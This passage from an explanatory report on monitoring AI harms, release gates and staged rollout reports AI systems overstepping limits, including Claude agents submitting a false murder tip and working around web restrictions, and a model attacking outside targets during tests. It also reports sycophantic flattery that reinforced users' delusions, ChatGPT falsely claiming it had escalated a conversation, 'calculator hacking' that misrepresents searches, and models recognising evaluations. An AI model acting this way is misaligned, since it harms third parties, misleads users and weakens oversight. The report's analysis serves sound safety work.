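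The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that Musk had joined in early on by reposting images of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis. On 6 January, X's head of product announced record engagement but, The New York Times notes, did not mention the images. The reposts show that the company's owner knew the tool could put real people in bikinis, and X left it open to everyone until 9 January. Neither the reposts nor the announcement proves that anyone at X foresaw the images of children. Still, the company seems to have accepted at least part of the risk, so the main remedy would have been to block the undressing of real people before release.

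On 26 January, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok in the EU. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had opened its own investigation two weeks earlier, though opening an investigation does not establish fault.

The restrictions also did not affect existing images. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X removed a post, its image remained available to anyone with the direct link. People may also have saved copies that X cannot delete. Correcting a system changes only its future output, so someone has to trace and repair the earlier damage separately. That is often impossible once the output has left the developer's servers or someone has acted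 on it.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

A single change to a chatbot's instructions can affect every reply it writes. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update to the code that prepares Grok's instructions brought back some old ones, which stayed active for 16 hours. On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public posts and called itself "MechaHitler". In an apology four days later, xAI said that the underlying language model had not changed.

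Two of the old lines were instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering. Grok could therefore match extremist views in a post as if they were part of its tone. Staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, disabled the bot that afternoon, and used ablation to find the lines responsible. xAI did not say how many replies were affected.

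The posts were public, so people who disliked them could see and report them. In a private chat, someone with extremist views might have liked hearing those views repeated and had no reason to complain. OpenAI's flattering GPT‑4o update raised the same difficulty, because many users liked the answers that made it harmful.

An automated test that sent Grok a few hostile posts every hour could have found the fault overnight. It would have taken little effort compared with the damage, and xAI already had reason to run one. In May 2025, an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt had made it bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company then promised extra checks on prompt changes and a 24-hour monitoring team. A check on prompt edits could still miss instructions added through a code update, as happened in July.

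Monitoring would not have settled how provocative Grok should be. The Verge reported that a few days before the episode, xAI had deliberately added a line to Grok's public prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the line on 8 July. The company said the old instructions had returned by accident, but their tone was close to that of the line it had added.

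### The Epic sepsis model

The sepsis model made by Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems, is an older example of harm that goes unnoticed because nobody checks the outcomes. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. The model calculated a risk score from each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerted staff when it was high. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it before Wong and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

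They compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Model would alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| Model would not alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff most needed help with patients who had not received antibiotics in time, but the model flagged such patients in only 183 of the 2,552 cases.

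Wong and colleagues also measured how well the scores ranked patients. When one patient with sepsis and one without were picked at random, the one with sepsis had the higher score 63% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%. Epic replied that the study had not included the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Tuning the threshold could have reduced missed cases by allowing more false alarms, or the reverse, but it could not have improved the ranking.

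Staff could see the false alarms, but a missed case produced no alert or record of an error, so it looked like an ordinary case of sepsis that doctors found later. The study did not measure how many patients the model harmed, since doctors and nurses were also watching for sepsis and could act without an alert. Any harm from the model would have come from misplaced trust in it, or from the time staff spent on more than 6,000 false alarms.

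Better monitoring would clearly have shortened this failure. Michigan Medicine had about eight sepsis cases a day, so it would have had 100 in less than two weeks. A detection rate estimated from 100 cases would have had a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, which is precise enough to show that the model was missing most cases. The hospital already had the diagnoses and only needed to compare them with the model's scores. The paper appeared in June 2021, 20 months after the last hospital stay it covered.

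In 2022, STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. In a later University of Michigan study of the original model, Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that it ranked patients correctly 87% of the time using scores from the whole hospital stay, but only 62% of the time using just the scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. Many of the high scores had therefore come too late to be useful. A hospital that checks outcomes can still be misled if it does not also check when each prediction was made.

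### Claude's actions on other people's websites

An AI agent can also affect people who never chose to use it. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was on a site that collects tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. Claude filled in a form saying it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

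CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the police learned of this on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. By then, 81 days had passed. The police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

Another Anthropic model under test sent the US State Department 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes a government statement that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, so the May application went unnoticed for roughly four months.

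Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the behavior into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in Claude's tool for fetching webpages.

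Anthropic says that in most cases Claude could not complete a task and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The false tip does not fit that description well. Claude's task was to act on whatever page it received, and the page contained a form. Anyone planning such a test could have expected some forms to matter to someone, so the risk was foreseeable even if nobody at Anthropic had considered this site.

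Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact. That seems right for the tip, though partly because someone or something at the receiving end had marked it as spam. If it had reached detectives, they might have spent time on it or contacted the victim's family, with no obvious way to know that an AI had written it.

People outside the product cannot be expected to detect such actions. A police department sees only one odd tip, and the State Department receives millions of visa applications a year. In the more serious cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, the two affected organizations it had managed to contact had not detected the activity themselves, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

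Anthropic had far better information because it stored transcripts of the tests, but it still did not find a January incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 until August. Staff came across the relevant transcripts while preparing material to share with METR. Stored logs shorten a detection delay only if someone searches them, and here an outside review gave staff a reason to look.

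A simple alert for any form submitted outside a list of approved test sites could have caught the false tip on the day Claude sent it. An alert limited to ".gov" addresses would have missed it, because the Philadelphia site's address ends in ".com".

Prevention would have been even better than an alert after submission, which comes too late to stop the first form. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This makes the tests less realistic, but a copy of a website can still show whether a model would submit a false tip, and the tip doesn't reach anyone.

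### Reliance and delusions

Some harms develop over weeks of conversation and cannot be traced to a single answer. In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Canada, asked ChatGPT about the number pi. Over the next 21 days, the chatbot convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. The New York Times examined the transcript and reported that Brooks asked more than 50 times for reassurance that the idea was real. He recognized the delusion after consulting Google's chatbot, Gemini.

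Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later tested parts of the transcript with classifiers that OpenAI and MIT had published in March 2025. The classifiers marked more than 85% of a sample of 200 ChatGPT messages as showing unwavering agreement with Brooks. Tools that could have flagged the conversation therefore existed before it began. Adler chose the transcript because he knew how it ended, so his test does not show how many harmless conversations the classifiers would flag.

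Brooks also tried to report the problem in the chat. ChatGPT told him it had passed the conversation to OpenAI for review, which it could not do. He might reasonably have believed the company already knew.

Brooks was one of seven plaintiffs who sued OpenAI in November 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it trains ChatGPT to recognize distress, calm conversations down and guide people toward real-world support.

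In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him over several months. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but the company never ended the conversations or alerted anyone. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death, and says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he broke its terms of use by getting around safeguards.

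If the parents' account of the flags is right, better detection would have made little difference, because OpenAI lacked an effective response to what it had already detected. Such a response is hard to design because ending a conversation may leave someone without support, and contacting a parent or the police raises privacy questions and can cause serious harm if the flag is mistaken.

The day the Raine family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. A model could therefore respond well to a test message about suicide and badly to the same message after weeks of conversation. Judges that grade one answer at a time have a similar weakness, because each reply may look like mild encouragement while the whole conversation shows the user losing sleep, withdrawing from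 friends and becoming more certain.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups may overlap. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users that month, so the shares come to about 560,000 people for the first group and 1.2 million for each of the others.

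These figures describe ChatGPT's users but provide little evidence of how ChatGPT affects them. Many of those people would have been in the same state without it, and some may have found it helpful. The evidence on heavy use has a similar limit. In a four-week experiment with 981 people, Fang and colleagues (2025), a team from MIT and OpenAI, found that those who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to types of conversation, but not to an amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more. Rao and colleagues list capturing such feedback loops between people and AI as an unsolved challenge in monitoring.

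### Harm spread thinly over many people

Even a complete log may not reveal harm that is small for each person or could easily have had another cause. Suppose the boot shop's chatbot wrongly tells two customers a day that they can't exchange their boots. Each log shows a polite answer and a customer who leaves, which is also how many good conversations end. The customers may just buy another pair elsewhere. After a year, 730 people have lost an exchange they were entitled to, and the shop may not have received a single complaint.

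A shop could find this error by comparing the answers with its rules. Harm to health is harder to find because there may be no wrong answer to look for. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million regular users, and 1 in 10,000 of them, or 1,000 people, would have a mental-health crisis in a given month without the chatbot. If the chatbot raises that risk by a fifth, 1,200 people will have a crisis.

The extra 200 cases would be serious, but nobody could tell which of the 1,200 they were. If the users are otherwise alike, there is a one-in-six chance that any given case would not have happened without the chatbot. Reading that user's conversations might change the odds, but it would rarely settle the question.

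The developer could instead give half its users a safer version and compare the two groups. Detecting a rise from 1 to 1.2 cases per 10,000 takes about 4 million users in each group, by the sample-size formula for comparing versions. The developer would also have to learn who had a crisis, and people who have one may stop using the service. Hospitals and public health agencies hold some of that information, but they seldom know which patients use a chatbot, let alone which version.

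## Evaluation gates before release

When harm is this hard to find after release, developers have a strong reason to look for faults beforehand. An evaluation gate makes that search a condition of release.

The boot shop could build a gate from its 300 old questions. Staff would choose the behaviors to test, such as giving the right refund deadline, offering an exchange and keeping other customers' orders private. They would then set a threshold for each behavior, usually by comparing the candidate (the version waiting for release) with the version in production. A fixed pass mark such as 90% means little by itself, because scores also depend on how hard the questions are.

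Next, staff would decide which results block a release and which only inform the decision. A wrong refund deadline might block it, while longer answers might only prompt a discussion. In May 2025, OpenAI's blocking tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It also tested for hallucination (false statements presented as fact) and deception, but used those results more to track overall progress than to block releases.

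A gate also needs someone who can overrule it, because tests are sometimes wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a published account of the model's tests, shows the share of acceptable answers on a hate-speech test falling from 0.943 to 0.868. It also reports that staff found the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's policies allow. That was a sound reason to release the model anyway.

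Before any release is waiting, the shop should name the person who can override a warning, preferably someone whose own project isn't at stake. The record of each decision should include the exact version, the scores, the reason and the person's name, so that staff can later check how often overridden warnings turned out to be right.

### A small gate and its errors

Suppose both versions answer the same 300 questions, and the result changes on one question in ten because the model words its answers differently each time. If the candidate is equally good, the difference in right answers averages zero, with a standard deviation of √(300 × 0.1), or about 5.5. The shop wants to stop any version that is 3 percentage points worse, which would get nine fewer answers right on average.

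| Questions | Largest drop the gate tolerates | Chance of blocking an equally good version | Chance of passing a version 3 points worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 8 answers | 6% | 46% |
| 300 | 4 answers | 21% | 20% |
| 300 | None | 46% | 6% |
| 1,200 | 18 answers | 5% | 5% |

With 300 questions, the shop can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other, but 1,200 questions are enough to bring both down to 5%.

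Adding checks produces more false alarms. If a gate has 20 independent checks and each wrongly blocks 5% of good versions, a version that is no worse on anything will pass all 20 only 36% of the time, and staff will soon get used to overriding the gate. Allowing repeated attempts lets more bad versions through. A version that is 3 points worse has a 20% chance of passing the gate in the second row, but a 49% chance of passing at least once in three independent tries.

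OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) uses the exact paired McNemar test to compare the candidate with the previous production model. The test ignores questions on which both models had the same result and checks whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain. If the result changed on 30 of the shop's questions, at least 21 would have to be losses for the drop to be significant at the 5% level. With 21 losses and 9 gains, the score would fall by 4 points.

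A drop can therefore be large without being statistically significant. GPT‑5.5 Instant's score on hate fell by 7.7 points, and OpenAI called the score comparable to its predecessor's, while a fall of 5.1 points on sexual content was significant. A gate that blocks only statistically significant drops lets a release through when a drop might be noise. The shop's third gate, which tolerates no drop at all, would block that release.

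Comparing each version only with the one before also lets small drops add up. On sexual content involving minors, four successive Instant models scored 0.924, 0.908, 0.845 and 0.810. The last drop was not significant, but the total decline was 11 points. Adding a fixed minimum score to the comparison would limit the total decline. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) shows that a May update to GPT‑5.5 Instant raised the score to 0.991, from the 0.829 that the original model scored on a later run. These tests use deliberately difficult requests and leave out ChatGPT's other safeguards, so failures are much rarer in ordinary use.

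### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. That month, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o that combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI trained the model partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

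The new reward signal from users' ratings was one of these changes. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

Some invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.7, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9. If one change moves 15% of the total reward weight from the primary signal to user ratings, the honest answer still wins by 0.84 to 0.73, so a test of that change alone would find nothing wrong. If three changes each move 15% to user approval, for a total of 45%, the flattering answer wins by 0.79 to 0.72.

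The combined model did well in offline evaluations, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT‑4o for some time, and its published guidelines for model behavior discouraged it, but no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI was also researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of the release process.

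OpenAI then had to weigh good metrics against the testers' unease. It launched the update because the users who had tried it responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". In its account, OpenAI does not say who made the decision. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It began a rollback on Monday.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because one of its measures was users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped train the model. If training leads a model to give answers that raters like, the model should get good ratings whether or not its advice is good.

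OpenAI described a choice between launching the update and withholding it, but the company could also have paused the release while staff measured the behavior that made testers uneasy. They could, for example, have given both versions a few hundred messages containing reckless plans or unfounded fears and counted how often each version endorsed them. A gate can require a targeted comparison like this whenever an expert raises a concern.

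### What OpenAI changed afterward

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also said it would treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It promised to let users opt in to an "alpha" phase, give more weight to hands-on testing, and explain small updates better.

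OpenAI published the sycophancy evaluation in August in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). GPT‑4o scored 0.145 and its successor 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model might have learned to satisfy the grader without becoming much more candid. The drop measured in real conversations is better evidence, because those were not a fixed set of test messages. But if the same grader scored them, any kind of sycophancy it couldn't detect would have been missed in both results.

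Several later OpenAI cards have no sycophancy section, including the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) and the August 2026 card for GPT‑5.6. OpenAI may still run the evaluation without publishing the score, and it has published results on related harms. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test set for emotional reliance in October 2025. By November, OpenAI's standard safety checks included emotional reliance and signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. For GPT‑5.3 Instant, the company added long conversations with simulated users, grading each of the model's replies.

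OpenAI has largely kept its promise to explain small updates by publishing test results for incremental releases, including unfavorable ones. Nearly 200 early-access partners tried GPT‑5.5 before release, which resembles the promised alpha phase, although the testers were partners rather than ordinary users who signed up. The system cards do not show how much weight OpenAI now gives to hands-on testing.

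The promise to block launches is harder to assess. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra had to pass alignment evaluations before staff could use it widely inside the company. But OpenAI has released models that did worse than their predecessors on sensitive tests.

In conversations with simulated users about self-harm, 9.9% of replies from the August 2026 version of GPT‑5.6 Sol were unacceptable, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced. The increase was statistically significant, but OpenAI launched the model after seeing no increase in undesirable responses during online tests.

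One reason for leniency was that the test uses simulated users who deliberately push the model toward bad answers. The older model had also improved sharply in a June update, and GPT‑5.6 Sol still scored above the May version's 85.2%.

The online evidence was probably weak, though. OpenAI warns in its GPT‑5.1 card that such measurements have wide error bars, because undesired responses are very rare and A/B tests are fairly small. If 5 responses in 100,000 are undesired, a test needs about 320,000 responses per version to reliably detect a doubling of that rate.

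OpenAI had made a similar decision in March. GPT‑5.3 Instant did worse than its predecessor on self-harm in offline tests, but online tests showed no increase, and the company launched it. In both the March and August cards, OpenAI promises in nearly the same words to investigate the disparities between offline and online results. If encouraging online results regularly outweigh a failed offline test, the test only informs the release decision. It would be clearer to set the rule in advance, including how many online responses the company needs before it can overrule an offline result.

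### How Deployment Simulation works

The forecasting method that OpenAI published in June 2026 is called Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the old reply.
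2. Have the candidate model write a new reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each known kind of misbehavior, grade the replies, and use the share of bad ones as the forecast.
5. After release, grade real replies with the same instructions and compare the results with the forecast.

The boot shop could do this by replaying last month's questions to a new model before switching. It would not have to guess which topics customers care about, because the sample would include them in their usual proportions. The last step also lets the shop check the forecast, which few gates allow.

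Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four versions of GPT‑5's reasoning model, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, from hateful content to false claims of finished work. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and software that calls the models directly, as the boot shop's chatbot does.

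When the real rate of a behavior rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 comparisons (92%). OpenAI's existing tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, were correct in 7 (54%). The sample is small, with all 13 comparisons drawn from three releases.

Three of the older tests' six misses were on extremism, where the models had not failed any prompts, so the scores could not show a change in either direction. Without those three comparisons, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the older tests 7 times. Across all 27 comparisons, including small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the older tests 16 times. The simulation is probably better, but the gap is less certain than it looks from the percentages.

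The simulation also had little advantage over assuming that nothing would change. For GPT‑5.4, it was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was no better. Eleven behaviors changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation was closer for eight of them. But a team can identify those behaviors only after release, and selecting them puts a forecast of no change at a disadvantage.

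OpenAI reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000. That is accurate enough to warn of a fivefold increase, but not to enforce a threshold such as "no more than 20% worse".

The most encouraging case and the largest error both involve "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. This first appeared in GPT‑5.1, when nobody at OpenAI was looking for it. Williams and colleagues later simulated that release and found that the automatic search would have found the behavior beforehand. For GPT‑5.4, they already had a grader for it and forecast a rate of 1.7 in 100,000, down from 11 for the previous model. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast and three times the previous model's rate, so a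 gate relying on the forecast would have wrongly shown an improvement.

To find the cause of the forecast errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT‑5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment. Because both the model and the conversations matched real use, any remaining error had to come from the simulated environment. The environment was the main source of the largest errors, and without it the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect this error came mainly from a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software in production. OpenAI has since fixed that difference.

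The team also revised its forecasts for GPT‑5.4 after the model's release. It registered predictions in March 2026, then improved the method and replaced them in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the results. It later corrected two errors in the figures it used for comparison.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. On a service with 10 million messages a day, a behavior could therefore occur almost 50 times a day without being measured. New kinds of misbehavior must be more common to be found. In the audit of about 700,000 real GPT‑5.4 conversations, a new type had to occur about once in 35,000 conversations before the team could expect to find it, and even this assumed that the search would catch anything that appeared at least ten times. OpenAI therefore still uses adversarial tests for rare but severe failures.

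OpenAI first tried the simulation before releasing a model with GPT‑5.4, mainly to check for large regressions. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) forecast that about 47 in 100,000 replies would break OpenAI's harassment policy, and Williams and colleagues later measured 63. In the GPT‑5.5 card, OpenAI called the method experimental and said some of its estimates had significant biases.

The method might have helped with the GPT‑4o update, because flattery occurs in ordinary conversations that nobody would choose as a hard test, though staff would still have needed to grade for flattery. The simulation also regenerates only one reply, so the earlier replies in each conversation come from the old model. Regenerating several replies did not meaningfully improve the forecasts in early experiments, but a model that slowly draws a user into a delusion could still look better in a single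 reply than over weeks.

### Simulating agents and using public data

An agent is harder to replay because its actions depend on files and services that have since changed. Letting it act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. If the boot shop's chatbot could issue refunds, replaying last month's conversations might refund some customers twice.

Williams and colleagues instead used a second model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The second model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only live services. A judge then compared a real session with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. The judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the second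 model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI used the same approach to test GPT‑6 Astra on 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without asking, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol, but Astra searched for login credentials more often. The judge mistook the simulated sessions for real ones only 42.6% of the time. OpenAI treats the results as evidence about use inside the company and warns that outside use may differ.

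Outsiders usually cannot run these simulations because they lack the private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

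In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that errors were about 37 times as large for behaviors connected with agents, such as false claims about tools, as for other behaviors. Most WildChat conversations are short, and about two-thirds of those sampled had at most two user messages.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and for those 11 the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll do not know whether this means that ordinary chats reveal something about behavior in dangerous situations or that Petri's overall scores largely reflect ordinary faults. They also acknowledge that their judge, an OpenAI model, may have favored other OpenAI models.

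Replaying its own customers' questions is a better option for the boot shop than using WildChat. It can do this whenever its supplier offers a new model, and keep the old model until it has the results.

### Models that recognize a test

Williams and colleagues gave GPT‑5.2 records of its own sessions and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of sessions from traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style wording or a request for a file called "solution.py".

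These results show that a model can identify a test when asked, but not whether it does so unprompted while working. To measure this, the researchers searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test. They found such statements in 26.8% of sessions designed to reveal scheming and 0.018% of real conversations.

It is less clear how recognizing a test affects a model's behavior. Apollo Research reports in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT‑5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples. These samples contained less deception overall, but this came from differences between test scenarios, and Apollo found no consistent link within individual scenarios. It could therefore neither show nor rule out that GPT‑5 behaved well because it had recognized the test.

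Recognition of evaluations has since become more common. In Apollo's tests of GPT‑6 Astra, the model's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much it reasoned. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test. The measured rate will be 0.5% if it recognizes half the tests and 0.01% if it recognizes 99% of them. A team could count only the samples in which the model showed no sign of recognizing the test, but some models may recognize a test without mentioning it in their reasoning.

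Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by mistake. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, so it may have attacked because it thought nothing was at stake. But the institute points out that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before taking harmful actions.

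Deployment Simulation reduces this problem but does not remove it. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of sessions, compared with 2.8% for GPT‑5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. OpenAI notes that the original sessions came from several models, so the comparison with them is not exact. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The improvement therefore does not seem to depend on awareness that Astra expressed.

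### Tests that become targets and new uses

Even a test that the model does not recognize can lose its value if developers train toward it. The prompt-injection tests for GPT‑5.4, which hide malicious instructions in material that the model reads, came from the same collection as its training data. OpenAI acknowledged that the scores therefore did not show how the model would handle new attacks. A boot shop has the same problem if it rewrites its prompt until the model passes all 300 test questions, because it may have improved only the answers to those questions.

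The usual remedy is to keep some tests away from the people and systems that improve the model. OpenAI wrote several of Astra's alignment tests after training finished. For its tests of known jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, it took half the prompts from an attacking model that had not supplied any training data. Even hidden tests become less reliable with reuse, because each time a team rejects a candidate and tries another, it selects for models that happen to do well on those tests.

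Teams also cannot test uses that do not exist yet. In its review of the GPT‑4o update, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus. Replaying old conversations would not fully solve this, because people may ask different things of a new model with new tools.

Use can change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates typically varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changes to system prompts and other settings may explain part of this. Either way, a gate's results apply only to the conditions in which the team ran it.

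### Which changes need the full set of tests

Gates delay releases, but automated tests don't have to make them less frequent. If a full set of tests takes one day and a team can test several candidates at once, each release arrives a day later, but the team can release just as often. Hands-on testing is harder to scale, so a team has to decide which changes need it.

OpenAI already decides whether to test a model's "pro" setting separately. GPT‑5's pro setting used the same model as the standard reasoning version, but with more parallel computation. OpenAI treated the standard version's safety results as a good guide to the pro setting and did not repeat the tests. For GPT‑5.5, OpenAI tested the pro setting separately where it judged that the extra computation could materially affect the risk or the safeguards needed.

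The boot shop could use a similar principle, and choose its tests according to what each change could affect.

| Change | Tests before release |
|---|---|
| New model or new training | Every evaluation, replayed conversations and hands-on testing |
| System prompt or reasoning setting | Every automated evaluation, compared with the current version |
| Document search, tools or memory | Questions that depend on them, including long and resumed conversations |
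| Serving code or hardware | The same questions on the old and new systems |
| Colors or layout of the chat window | A short automated check |

The second row is justified even for a one-line edit, since Anthropic's length limit for Claude Code was a prompt change of that kind. After the GPT‑4o episode, OpenAI concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". The company had expected that update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it in advance.

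The team may have to release an urgent security fix after only the short check. It can then run the remaining tests while the fix is live, with a named person responsible for acting on the results.

Staff will sometimes put a change in the wrong row. The shop can measure how often this happens by running every test on a random 5% of the changes it considers minor. If it makes 700 such changes a year, it will run 35 extra full tests. If two of those tests reveal a fault that the short check missed, the shop should expect about 40 such faults among the 700 changes, although with so small a sample the true number could be from about 5 to 130.

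## Staged rollout

Some faults will get past any gate, including the 40 or so a year that the boot shop's short check might miss. A staged rollout limits how many customers encounter them, because the team can hold or withdraw the release at each step. Jönsson and colleagues want teams to set the threshold for each step in advance but treat it as provisional. Their reason is that evidence from the latest stages deserves the most weight, although by then the most people are already using the release.

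### The stages in order

Staff usually get a release first. They notice crashes and plainly wrong answers, and they can describe a problem directly to the engineer who caused it. But they are few, and they know the product too well to use it as customers would. Staff at a boot shop, for example, are unlikely to ask in Welsh how to return boots bought with a gift card. If staff find a serious fault, the team fixes it and starts again. Otherwise, the release is ready for a harder test.

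In shadow running, the service sends a copy of each customer's request to the new version, which answers in the background. The customer sees only the old version's answer, and the team logs both. Unlike replaying past conversations, this tests the new version on current requests, documents and servers. The shop could count how often the two versions give different refund deadlines, read those cases, and decide whether to show the new version to any customers.

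Shadow running roughly doubles the computing cost of the requests it copies. Customers see only the old version's answers, so it can't show how they would react to the new version's, and their follow-up questions respond to the old ones. The team must also block the new version from acting on live systems.

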